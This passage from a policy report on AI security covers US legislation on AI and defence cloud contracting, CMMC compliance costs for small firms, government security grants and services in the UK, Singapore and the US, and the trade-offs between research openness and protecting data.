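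Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not in itself impose security standards, but it could bring some duties, because the 2022 incident-reporting law applies to companies in such sectors. Many AI developers may already be covered as part of the information technology sector, which is a reason to doubt that they need a separate one. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to be covered eventually, in their own sector or an existing one. He noted that the space and cloud industries have made similar requests.

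The proposed definition covers organisations whose "primary purpose" is developing or running AI. This could include a three-person chatbot startup but exclude a large cloud provider that trains models for others and earns most of its money from ordinary storage and computing. The government would do better to designate particular services according to how many others would fail without them.

Hayden also predicted that agencies would fight over who would lead. Supporters of CISA point out that it already manages eight sectors and has experience with cross-sector problems. But the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI under the Trump administration, and CISA is not part of the new White House AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' concern that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators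 without CISA. As of early December, the administration had apparently not designated AI as a sector.

### The defence cloud bill

The *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025*, a bill from Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Pat Fallon, a Republican, would use the Pentagon's buying power to protect its data and competition among its suppliers. The government would keep exclusive rights to its data. A supplier that received Pentagon data for an AI project could not use it without permission and would have to keep it separate from other data on its systems. Penalties would include fines and loss of the contract.

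The bill forbids large suppliers to train or improve their commercial products on this data without the department's express permission. A supplier counts as large if its defence contracts reached $50 million in any of the previous five fiscal years. Encryption alone cannot prevent such use, because the supplier needs to read the data to do its job. If a public model were trained on military maintenance records, some of their contents might reappear in answers to other customers. Senior purchasing officials could grant exemptions for national security, but they would have to report and explain each one.

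The bill would also require suppliers to compete for every purchase of cloud computing, data infrastructure or large AI models. The department would have to reduce barriers for small businesses and companies new to defence work, and favour systems that work across several clouds unless that was impractical or dangerous. Using several clouds makes it easier to replace a supplier or survive an attack on one, but it also means more copies of the data, more accounts and more settings that could be misconfigured.

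Supporters of the bill, including Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt, who sponsored a Senate version, worry that the Pentagon will become dependent on a few large companies. NSPM-11 also criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Officials who want immediate access to new models have a reason to oppose the bill's method of holding a competition for each purchase, because competitions take time. A large supplier that already has the contracts might also prefer the current arrangement.

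The bill is less specific about small suppliers than about data. It directs the department to reduce barriers but does not provide money, shorten the security requirements or reserve any contracts. A startup could gain the right to compete and still be unable to afford CMMC certification. The bill does not appear to have become law. If Congress took it up again, it would have to change at least the due date of the first annual report on competition, which is 15 January 2027.

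## Grants, guidance and shared services for small firms

A start-up that cannot afford CMMC certification may still hold data or write software that much larger companies depend on. Small firms build training environments, label images, maintain free tools and adapt models for narrow uses such as reading X-rays. An intruder who breaks into one of them may also reach its customers. The theft at Mercor began when hackers tampered with LiteLLM, a tool that a small start-up maintains. Roughly three-quarters of the Pentagon's about 200,000 suppliers are small businesses, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

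Large customers can pass their security duties down to small suppliers. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), subcontractors that handle the government's protected information must file their own assessment results, so the rules can apply to a ten-person firm that has no direct contract with the department.

### What the same rule costs a small firm

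Some security costs rise with the size of a company, because every employee needs a login and every laptop needs protection. But the cost of reading the rules, writing the plan and dealing with the assessor hardly changes, whether the firm has ten staff or ten thousand. A fixed cost of $100,000 is 5 percent of turnover for a firm that takes in $2 million a year, and could wipe out its profit. For a company with a turnover of $2 billion, it is 0.005 percent.

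CMMC provides real figures. In the rule that established the programme, the Department of Defense (2024) estimated what companies would spend on proving that they met its requirements:

| Assessment | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, by the firm itself, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2, by the firm itself, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, by outside assessors, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
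| Level 3, by government assessors, over three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |

Small firms pay more at the lowest level because they usually have no security staff. The department assumed a small firm would hire a specialist at about $260 an hour for work that a larger company's own employees do for under $100 an hour.

A small firm pays 11 percent less than a large one for outside certification at Level 2, but its turnover may be a thousand times smaller. The yearly cost is about 1.7 percent of a $2 million turnover and 0.002 percent of a $2 billion one. The assessors' fee is only $31,234 of the small firm's bill, while consultants to help it through the process cost about $46,000. A director also has to give up 122 hours, or about three working weeks, and a start-up may find that time harder to spare than the money.

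These estimates assume that the firm passes at the first attempt. They also leave out the cost of the Level 1 and Level 2 security measures themselves, because contractors have been required to have those since 2017 at the latest. The federal Small Business Administration, or SBA (2026), counted more of the costs and put the total at up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the SBA and the Pentagon are both right, proving compliance accounts for less than a fifth of the total, and most of the money goes on becoming secure.

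The SBA was arguing for relief from the rule, so its figures may be high, but the Pentagon's look low. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification CMMC Program* (2026) says the office had already told the Pentagon that its cost estimates were too low. One contractor told ExecutiveGov, a federal contracting publication, that a practice assessment alone had cost $40,000, more than the Pentagon expected assessors to charge for the real one.

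The Pentagon estimated the cost of new security measures only for Level 3. Installing them would cost a small firm $2.7 million and a larger one $21.1 million, with yearly running costs of $490,000 and $4.12 million. A small network is much cheaper to protect than a large one, but at Level 2 proving that it is protected costs a small firm nearly as much as a larger one. Small firms would therefore gain most from cheaper ways of checking, although the $2.7 million installation cost at Level 3 is still more than many of them earn in a year.

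### Why the Pentagon suspended the audits

Many more contractors were due to need outside certification to win work from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), attributes the suspension to compliance costs that were forcing innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still protect the government's data and assess themselves, and officials will inspect some of them.

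There were also far too few assessors. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 companies needed an audit, but only roughly 100 organisations could perform one. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had not documented how it would cope with a shortage.

The Pentagon's cost estimate assumes that three assessors each spend 40 hours on a small firm. According to GAO, there were 633 certified assessors in December 2025. Working in teams of three for 50 weeks a year, they could certify roughly 10,500 firms annually. Certifying 100,000 would take them more than nine years, and each certificate lasts only three years. Less qualified staff can fill some places on a team, which would speed this up, but probably not enough to end the shortage.

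The department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked industry about reform, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, disagreed in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, writing that this was not the moment to loosen the standard. The 2019 audit of contractors who had certified themselves supports that view. By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

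Suspending the audits saves small firms money but does not make them more secure. A government can instead keep the requirement and help small firms meet it by explaining what to do, paying part of the cost, doing some of the work itself or getting the firms' cloud providers to do some of it.

### Written guidance

Guidance is free, and any firm can use it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes many of the US government's technical standards, published a quick-start guide for small businesses in 2024. It covers six tasks: deciding who is responsible, listing what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding and recovering. Advice for small businesses from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assigns jobs to the chief executive, a security manager and the head of IT, though in a ten-person firm one person may fill all three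 roles.

The Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote "Secure Innovation" for technology start-ups. Its five principles are to know the threats and to secure the firm's business environment, products, partnerships and growth. The last two go beyond computer security. A founder who follows the advice would ask who is behind an investor's money before giving that investor a board seat, a step that most technical checklists leave out.

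Nobody knows how many firms follow this guidance. People had downloaded Singapore's free security toolkits more than 9,000 times by early 2025, but downloading a toolkit does not secure a firm's systems. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity for Small Business Pilot Program* (2024) cites a 2022 survey in which over 30 percent of small and mid-size US businesses had no written plan for responding to an attack. Free guidance had existed for years by then. Following the security agencies' ten steps for AI data takes even more work, since someone has to manage signing keys and ledgers.

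### Grants and vouchers

The UK's Secure Innovation Security Reviews subsidise a visit from a security professional. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews* gives the price as £3,000, of which the government pays £2,500 and the firm £500. Firms in emerging technology can apply, and the government's innovation agency approves those that meet its criteria, first come, first served. The security agencies behind the scheme are the National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ.

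The professional who carries out the review writes a report tailored to the firm and checks on progress six months later, according to *Funding for Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, a page for businesses in Northern Ireland. Firms can also get £300 towards Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic protections such as firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on who has access. An earlier round offered 500 reviews. The current one offers just over 300 and closes on 31 January 2027, and the scheme could reach 1,000 firms by 2029. At £2,500 each, 1,000 reviews would cost the government £2.5 million. The number of firms that have completed a review is harder to establish than the number of places offered.

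Singapore pays for more of the work of fixing security weaknesses. Under the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CISO as-a-Service to develop Cybersecurity Health Plan*, a consultant acts as the firm's chief information security officer, checks its defences, writes a plan and helps fix the problems. The government pays up to 70 percent of the cost. When the agency announced the scheme in 2023, it said this funding would cover the first year.

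Small firms and non-profits incorporated in Singapore can also get help with certification fees. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Certification for the Cyber Trust mark* lists a subsidy of up to S$1,375 for an organisation with ten or fewer devices, and S$225 more for certifying its cloud, industrial or AI security. The subsidy covers only a first certificate and ends on 6 February 2028. Businesses can get separate funding for approved security products under the EDGE Grant, which replaced an older grant on 30 September 2026, according to the agency's *EDGE Cybersecurity Solutions*.

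Since 2022, the US Small Business Administration (SBA) has run a cybersecurity pilot programme that funds states and universities to train and advise small firms. Firms cannot apply for the money directly. One round gave $6 million to six state entities, according to Security Magazine's *US Small Business Administration announces 6M in cybersecurity grants*. The round for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 shared $3 million among three grantees, including Dakota State University, according to the grants site Granted. That is about nine cents for each of the 34 million US small businesses. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, and it is unclear whether the SBA has funded another round or how many firms the programme has helped.

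### Free services for defence suppliers

The NSA offers free security services to any company that has a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information. It warns participants about hackers who target defence suppliers and gives them software that imitates an attacker to find weaknesses in their networks. To enrol, a firm confirms that it is eligible and signs an agreement. GAO counted about 1,600 participants in August 2025. It noted that the services can help a company meet only some of the CMMC requirements, and those only partly.

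A second Pentagon programme, Project Spectrum, gives small and medium-sized firms free training and tools. Its advisers can also help them write the documents that certification requires. In July 2025, 21,535 companies were participating. A third programme offers more intensive help by pairing inexperienced suppliers with established contractors, but it had only 65 pairs. Industry representatives told GAO that such resources were generally helpful.

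The NSA's eligibility rule excludes many firms that matter to AI. A start-up that sells training environments only to commercial laboratories has no defence contract, although a foreign intelligence service might want its files more than those of a company that makes bolts for the Navy. The government could instead admit firms based on the information they hold, starting with suppliers nominated by the AI developers that join the partnerships in the June 2026 memorandum. Those developers know which suppliers hold files whose theft would harm them.

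### Safer settings from cloud providers

A cloud provider can prevent a common mistake for all its new customers by changing its default settings. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to new storage unless the customer allows it. Since 2019, Microsoft's default settings for new organisations have required a second proof of identity at login. Customers get this protection without applying or paying for it, even if they have never heard of the risk.

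Default settings don't prevent every leak. Customers who joined before the settings changed may still have the old ones, and anyone can switch the new ones off in a hurry and forget to switch them back on. A block on public storage would probably not have stopped the leak of Microsoft's 38 terabytes, because an employee had created a link that gave access to the account even though it was private.

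Providers also have a reason to charge extra for security. Microsoft did so for the detailed logs that revealed the 2023 email intrusion, and agreed to give them to more customers for free only after government pressure. A government that buys a lot of cloud computing can ask for free logs on behalf of small firms, which could not negotiate this themselves.

### How many firms take part

| Scheme | Firms taking part | Firms that could | Share |
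|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials, UK (February 2024) | just over 31,000 | more than 5 million | about 0.6% |
| Singapore's certificates (2026) | fewer than 500 | 300,000 | under 0.2% |
| NSA services (August 2025) | about 1,600 | about 200,000 | 0.8% |
| Project Spectrum (July 2025) | 21,535 | about 150,000 | 14% |

The British figures come from The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The Singaporean figures, from Louhaidia's *Singapore Cyber Essentials 2025*, are less reliable because Louhaidia was trying to persuade security companies that they had a market there. The American shares are based on GAO's count of defence suppliers. They would be even smaller if based on the Pentagon's estimate for its 2025 rule, which was more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity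 Standards*.

Low percentages matter less if the firms most likely to be targeted take part. The 5 million British organisations include hairdressers and plumbers, who hold little data a spy would want. The share of AI suppliers that have joined a scheme would be more useful to know, but these figures don't include it.

### What the evaluations measured

Cyber Essentials has the most evidence behind it. In a 2015 test that the UK government cites, Such and colleagues found that the scheme's controls dealt with 99 percent of a set of weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet, all of which remained without the controls. This shows that the controls work against common attacks when applied properly, but the test did not measure how well a busy firm applies them, or whether it still does so six months after certification.

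In the government's 2024 impact evaluation, 82 percent of surveyed organisations with current or lapsed certificates were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Confidence is a weak measure of protection, because a firm that hasn't noticed an intruder may still feel safe. These results also include no comparison with firms that never held a certificate.

CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an official 2023 finding that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80 percent fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The minister responsible for cybersecurity later put the difference at 92 percent in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, and said the government could now prove that the scheme worked.

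The figures don't prove that, because firms choose whether to get certified, and careful firms are more likely to do so. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose careful firms have a 1 percent chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 5 percent chance, and the certificate makes no difference to either. If 90 percent of certified firms are careful, but only 30 percent of the others, the claim rates are:

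- certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%
- uncertified: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%

Certified firms would make 63 percent fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect. But even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, careful firms would have to claim less than about a twelfth as often as careless ones for that difference alone to explain a 92 percent gap. That seems unlikely, so the controls probably account for part of the gap.

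Insurance claims also mostly reflect crimes that victims notice, such as ransomware and fraud. A start-up that doesn't know a foreign agency has copied its model will not make a claim. The evidence for Cyber Essentials is therefore of little use in judging how well it protects against espionage, which is the main reason governments give for protecting AI firms.

The evidence for the other schemes is much thinner. After the pilot of the British security reviews, 98 percent of participants felt they knew enough to identify threats to their business, and 89 percent thought their £500 was well spent, according to Business West's *Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme for UK Tech Startups Launched*. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether the reviews, Singapore's subsidies, the SBA's pilot, the NSA's services or the written guidance reduce successful attacks.

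The British scheme could produce better evidence at little cost. If more firms applied than it could fund, it could choose among the eligible ones by lottery and track both the winners and the losers. The losers would be a fair comparison because they had also wanted a review. By the usual statistical standards, an evaluator would need about 430 firms in each group to detect a fall from 10 to 5 percent in the share of firms that have an incident each year. One round of 300 grants is too small, but 1,000 grants would be enough. The evaluator could also scan both groups from outside for open databases and outdated software, since the results would not depend on firms noticing and reporting attacks.

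### Objections to paying

Some of the money will go to firms that would have bought the protection anyway. If 60 of every 100 firms that took the British grant would have paid for a review themselves, the government would spend £250,000 to get 40 extra reviews, or £6,250 for each. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most defence suppliers in a Redspin survey already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it after the Pentagon suspended the requirement. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may have been unusually committed to certification. Still, a subsidy for certification could easily go to companies that expect their customers to demand it. Ten-person firms with no such customers are less likely to pay for a review themselves, so grants to them probably waste less money.

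Security also weakens after a review, as employees leave, programmers create new keys and somebody opens a folder to help a customer. The Pentagon's chief information officer has criticised CMMC for relying too much on assessments at one point in time. Cyber Essentials certificates last a year, and the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* warns that some of its totals include certificates that may have lapsed. Singapore subsidises only a firm's first certificate. This avoids paying established users again, but the help stops just as the firm faces its first renewal. A smaller payment in the second year, if the firm passes a quick check, would be a reasonable compromise.

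Having to apply for a grant can put off the smallest firms. If an application takes a founder 20 hours and an hour is worth $100, it costs $2,000, about the same for a firm with five employees as for one with 200. Awarding grants first come, first served also favours firms that have staff to watch for announcements and write applications. The NSA's enrolment process is a better model for small sums. The government could check eligibility from tax and company records and ask for receipts later. Some firms would cheat, but losing a few small grants may cost less than making every applicant write a proposal.

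Small firms will find it hard to avoid relying on a few large cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can protect millions of small customers better than those customers would protect themselves, but a flaw in one of their services can expose everyone who uses it at once. Government subsidies for one provider's security products would make it harder for customers to leave that provider. Governments would do better to pay for a result, such as a tested backup outside the firm's main provider, and let the firm choose the supplier.

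Shared specialists create a similar risk. A firm that needs 40 hours of expert help a year could share one specialist with dozens of others, and Singapore's consultants work in roughly this way. But a specialist with administrator access to 40 companies is an attractive target. In July 2021, criminals exploited software from Kaseya that IT contractors used to manage their clients' computers, and reached as many as 1,500 businesses. A shared specialist should have a separate account at each firm, with access that expires when the job is done.

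### A grant for a ten-person AI firm

Suppose an American company with ten employees and $2 million in annual revenue builds training environments and adapts small models for hospitals. It rents its servers from one cloud provider and stores five terabytes of data.

It should start with measures that cost nothing but an afternoon. It can set a spending limit, delete keys that nobody uses, block public access to its storage and remove the accounts of people who have left. A grant could then pay for the following, in this order:

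| Purchase | First-year cost | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two physical security keys for each person | $1,000 | Makes a stolen password useless by itself |
| Outside review, with a second visit after six months | $4,000 | Finds the firm's own weak points |
| 40 hours of a specialist's time | $10,400 | Fixes what the review found |
| Backup with a second provider | $1,400 | Allows recovery from ransomware or an outage |
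| Password manager and laptop protection | $2,800 | Stops common malware |
| Storage for detailed logs | $1,200 | Shows what an intruder reached |
| **Total** | **$20,800** | |

The review is priced at roughly the British figure and the specialist at the Pentagon's hourly rate. The other prices are rough assumptions. Security keys come first because a stolen password is one of the easiest ways in. They are small devices that a person plugs in or taps when logging in, and a fake login page cannot copy them. The specialist comes after the review so that the 40 hours are spent on real problems. The total is about a fifth of what the Pentagon expected a small firm to spend on Level 2 certification, and nearly all of it goes towards protection.

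If the government paid 70 percent, as Singapore does for its consultants, it would pay $14,560 and the firm $6,240, or about 0.3 percent of the firm's turnover. The government could hold back a third of its share until the six-month visit confirmed that the firm had fixed the main problems and could restore its data from the backup. After that, the backup, software and logs would cost $5,400 a year and a day of the specialist's time about $2,100, a total of $7,500 a year that the firm could probably pay by itself. Public money is easiest to justify where a theft would hurt the firm's customers or the country more than the firm, as in the investment model discussed earlier.

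These purchases should stop most amateurs and many professional criminals looking for an easy target. They would do much less against an employee who decides to sell the company's work. In a firm of ten, nearly everyone can open nearly everything, and requiring a second person's approval for each download would slow everyone down. The purchases also would not reliably stop malware that arrives in an update to a trusted tool, as happened with LiteLLM, or attacks that exploit a flaw in the cloud provider's own systems. Poisoned examples in a public dataset would get through too. A foreign intelligence service that specifically targeted the firm would probably succeed.

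The firm can limit the damage from such attackers by keeping less of its work on its own systems. A large AI developer that orders training environments could let the firm's ten staff build them on the developer's guarded servers, as many of Mercor's customers do with the experts Mercor supplies. A thief who broke into the small firm's systems would then find invoices and emails, but not the environments. The developer has already paid for the protection, so ten more accounts cost it little, though it has to monitor how they are used. A supplier with five such customers would have to work on five separate systems and could not easily reuse its own tools, so it would probably charge more.

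## What strict protection costs in openness and innovation

Working on guarded servers is inconvenient, and this is part of a larger problem for AI research, which is that people cannot check, combine or build on data they cannot see.

### The argument in the Senate

At the September 2023 Senate hearing, three witnesses and several senators disagreed about how much openness to give up (Hendrix, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press, 2023).

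In his written testimony, Jensen argued that closed systems are more secure "but they struggle to learn". He gave the example of China, whose government can gather data centrally and direct it at a chosen goal, but he called its system brittle. He accepted that some data must stay secret, but complained that American agencies hide data from each other, which leaves the government's models with too little data.

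Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, was less worried about who invents a technology than about who puts it to use. He argued that a country gains most from AI, as from electricity, by spreading it through the whole economy. He counted 159 universities in the United States that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, and 29 in China. Ding preferred "running faster" to a "Fortress America" that would try to stop every leak from research partnerships that might help China. Running faster accepts some leaks because foreign partners also bring American companies new ideas.

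Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that freely sharing papers, code and trained models had put the United States ahead. He wanted basic models to be open, like the software underlying the internet, with commercial products built on top. He opposed any law requiring or preventing openness. Meta was giving its models away and benefiting from outsiders' improvements, so LeCun had an interest in the matter. Meta did not publish the data used to train those models, and his argument applies much less to data.

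Senator James Lankford replied that AI was still at an early stage, when a research partner learns of each advance almost as soon as the Americans do. Senator Michael Bennet said weak export controls and poor protection of intellectual property had let China nearly match the United States in space without paying the full cost of development.

Lankford's distinction is useful because guarding a finished product that others already sell achieves little. But secrecy also does the most damage during early research, when nobody knows which approach will work and laboratories learn from each other's failures.

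As a compromise for the most powerful models, Ding suggested that developers keep the weights and let customers query the model over the internet, which allows developers to set rules and refuse Chinese users. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic have since shown how much a determined customer can copy through this kind of access.

### What happened to satellites

Ding and Bennet both cited the history of US satellite exports. Ding said the United States relaxed its controls after Chinese companies found European suppliers, while Bennet said China caught up because there were no controls.

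According to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the US government mostly regulated commercial satellites as weapons from 1976 until 1996, when it moved them to the Commerce Department's looser export-control list. That same year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Engineers from two American companies helped investigate, and officials feared their advice would also improve China's missiles. Congress put satellites back under the State Department's arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), effective March 1999.

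American satellite manufacturers soon reported heavy losses. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) cites a trade association's estimate that their share of the world market fell from 75 to 45 percent in nearly two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) reports a smaller drop, from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005.

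Foreign companies made a selling point of avoiding American parts. The French manufacturer Alcatel announced an "ITAR-free" satellite, and its market share grew from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, according to The Space Review. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) describes an Indonesian satellite that a European company was building without controlled parts so that a cheaper Chinese rocket could launch it. A Canadian supplier told the magazine that licensing delays had led it to buy less from the United States.

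Estimates of the lost sales vary widely:

| Who estimated | Period | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| US government survey | 2003–2006 | $588 million |
| US government survey | 2009–2012 | $247 million to $500 million |
| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | about $1.9 billion |

The last two rows divide each total by the number of years. The association, which was lobbying for looser rules, put its total at $21 billion in Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. The government figures also rely on companies' own reports of their losses.

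Hoffner argues that the damage was smaller than the industry claimed. The American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while the arms rules still applied. Manufacturing statistics count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order. Many of the satellites in the "before" figures had therefore been ordered under the earlier arms rules. The dot-com collapse also bankrupted several American satellite companies in the early 2000s. Even the best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite contained controlled American parts, and its maker had dropped the line by 2013.

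The Office of Space Commerce dates the new rules to May 2014. Before the change, the Defense Department reviewed each controlled item. An item stayed under the arms rules if it was inherently military, or if it gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and almost nobody else could supply it. Communications satellites and thousands of kinds of parts moved to the Commerce list, and many of these items could go to close allies without a licence. Spy satellites and 16 specific technologies stayed under the arms rules. Exports to China remained banned.

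Neither account given to the Senate fits this history well. The relaxed export controls Ding described mainly helped sales to allies, so they do not show what happens when the United States relaxes controls on a rival. Bennet spoke of a "complete lack of export controls" over the previous ten years, but satellite sales to China were banned throughout. His complaint about intellectual property may be sounder, though requiring licences does little to prevent theft.

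The two men were also measuring different things. Ding was thinking of the business and contacts that American companies lose, while Bennet was thinking of how far China had come. Settling the argument would require estimating how much faster China would have advanced without the controls. Hoffner recommended research on this in 2020.

The satellite case offers better evidence about universities. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that 28 percent of the universities using the export control system had changed their research spending because of the controls, compared with 9 percent of companies. That group included only 46 universities, so 28 percent is about 13 of them. Universities were probably affected more because US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign student as an export, even in an American laboratory. If similar rules covered training data, a professor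 would have to check the nationality of everyone with access to the data. Dagher's proposed ban on data sales would mostly avoid this problem because it exempts public datasets.

### What a data law did to European firms

Satellite makers reported their own losses, but researchers have used cloud bills to measure the effects of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more directly. The law, which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to secure personal data, report breaches, keep records of how they use data and, in many cases, delete it on request.

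Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used a large cloud provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare European firms with American firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud services before the law. They left out firms that used data centres on both continents, because the law covered only part of those firms' data. The two groups had followed similar trends until the law took effect, so the law probably caused any gap that opened afterwards.

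By the second year, European firms were storing about 26 percent less data and using 15 percent less computation than if they had kept pace with American firms. Their storage could still have grown over that time. If American firms' storage had grown by 50 percent, for instance, European firms' storage would have grown by about 11 percent (1.5 × 0.74 = 1.11).

The fall in computation suggests that the firms were not just clearing out files they never used. Demirer and colleagues found that data and computation work as complements, meaning that a firm with less data also has less use for processing power. They then estimated how large a rise in the cost of data would explain the firms' behaviour, and what that rise did to total costs:

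1. The law raised the cost of data by 22 percent on average.
2. Data made up only 23 percent of what firms spent on data and computation together, so that combined cost rose by 3.9 percent.
3. Data and computation are in turn a small part of what most firms spend. Production costs therefore rose by 0.6 percent in software, 0.2 percent in other services and 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

The increase totaled €18.1 billion a year across all European firms in these industries. The cost of data rose less for larger firms, which fits the evidence that compliance burdens small firms most.

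The results are similar for start-ups and for firms that used only this provider, so the firms probably did not just move their data elsewhere. One of the four economists works for Microsoft, which sells cloud services.

These percentages are a poor guide to what security rules would cost AI developers. The study measures the effect of the GDPR as a whole and cannot separate the security requirements from the duties to keep records and answer customers' requests. It also uses the cost of storing data as the price of data. A simulated workplace that costs $300,000 to build costs very little to store, so a 22 percent rise in storage costs would hardly matter to its owner, but a rule against showing it to foreign staff might matter a great deal. The study excludes multinationals, which include most of the largest AI developers, and its main results end in March 2020, before the boom in generative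 AI.

Demirer and colleagues also left out the benefits of privacy and any effect on innovation. Other research that they review found less investment in technology ventures and fewer new apps after the law, although one study found no short-term effect on internet infrastructure. The fall in storage also has a benefit, since nobody can steal data that a firm has not kept. But Demirer and colleagues do show that firms keep less data and do less computing when data becomes more expensive to hold. A security rule that made data much more expensive to hold would probably have a similar effect.

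### How openness helps security

Outsiders can find mistakes in a public dataset. Carlini and colleagues could find the lapsed web addresses in image datasets because anyone could download the lists. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to more than a thousand known images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a public list of billions of pictures. Its owners withdrew it and later published a cleaned version. A company's private collection of web images could contain the same links without outsiders finding out.

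Openness also lets scientists check each other's results. According to AGORA's copy of the Action Plan, rigorous academic experiments often depend on access to a model's weights and training data. In research on poisoning, for example, Souly and colleagues and later teams depended on models they could train themselves. Without such models, a developer would have to take another company's word for how well a defence works.

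Open models give small companies some independence from their suppliers. A start-up can run one on its own machines or move it to another cloud after a breach or a price rise. A hospital can adapt one without sending patients' records to the developer. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, told the White House in 2025 that free software had added an estimated $8.8 trillion in value for its users, and that start-ups would spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. These figures cover software in general, and nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for open training data.

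Making a model or dataset open does not guarantee that anyone will inspect it. IFP acknowledges that an open model may contain a backdoor and that there is no reliable way to detect one. Even when hashes were published, users often did not check them, as with the face datasets mentioned earlier.

### What a release cannot undo

A cloud provider that finds a flaw in its service can fix it for everyone at once, but the publisher of a dataset or an open model can only ask people to stop using the old copy. Withdrawing LAION-5B did not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

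Limiting the first release to trusted people may not help for long. LeCun told the senators that Meta had vetted the researchers who could download its first LLaMA model. He did not mention that someone had posted the weights on a public message board about a week after the release in February 2023.

A dataset may also become more dangerous after publication. Records with the names removed can become identifiable when someone publishes a second dataset that can be matched to them. Lab notes that only a specialist could use today may be more dangerous once a model can explain them.

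A developer cannot take back a dataset once it is open, so it makes sense to wait when the possible harm is severe and poorly understood. Waiting also has drawbacks, especially if a rival is about to publish something similar. IFP favors securing models that would give attackers a strong advantage in areas such as hacking and biotechnology, and supporting openness for the rest. This requires testing models for those abilities before release, and the tests can miss abilities that a skilled user later draws out.

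### Between open and closed

Many valuable datasets are too sensitive to publish but too useful to lock away. Several arrangements let people use such data without giving everyone a copy, or at least let the public know what a developer used:

| Arrangement | Who gets in | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Anyone to the lowest tier, approved researchers to the others | At once for open data, usually weeks for the rest | Reviews, and a secure system at each institution |
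| Secure research environment | Approved people with an approved project | Usually weeks or months | Operator's staff and machines, slower research |
| National research resource, secure track | Researchers whose proposals succeed | After a review | Mostly public money and donated computing |
| Public summary of training data | Everyone, but only to a description | When the model comes out | Developer's time, some loss of secrecy |

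**Tiered access** restricts data according to its sensitivity. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, publishes some datasets freely and restricts others. Stony Brook University's *Working with NIH Controlled-Access Data* lists genomes, clinical records and medical images among the restricted collections. Researchers need approval to use them and may also need a special computing environment to meet the security standards.

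NIH's *2026 Extramural Community Days* (2026), the notice for an April training event, lists proof of identity among the requirements. It also refers to SP 800-171, the federal security standard on which CMMC's middle level is based. A university genomics laboratory therefore has to meet much the same requirements as a defence contractor. The policy may change again. NIH consulted on a draft from December 2025 to March 2026, and its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains the responses. NIH's chief information officer, Falvella (2026), links the security requirements to keeping the trust of the people who contributed their data.

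If each approved university downloads the data, each has to pay for its own protected system, and every copy is another target. **Secure research environments** avoid this by keeping one copy in one place and having researchers log in to use it. Many of them follow the "Five Safes", a set of questions that came out of Britain's Office for National Statistics:

- **Safe projects:** Is this an appropriate use of the data?
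- **Safe people:** Are the researchers trained, and likely to follow the rules?
- **Safe settings:** Does the system prevent copying and unauthorised access?
- **Safe data:** Has someone removed names and other details the project does not need?
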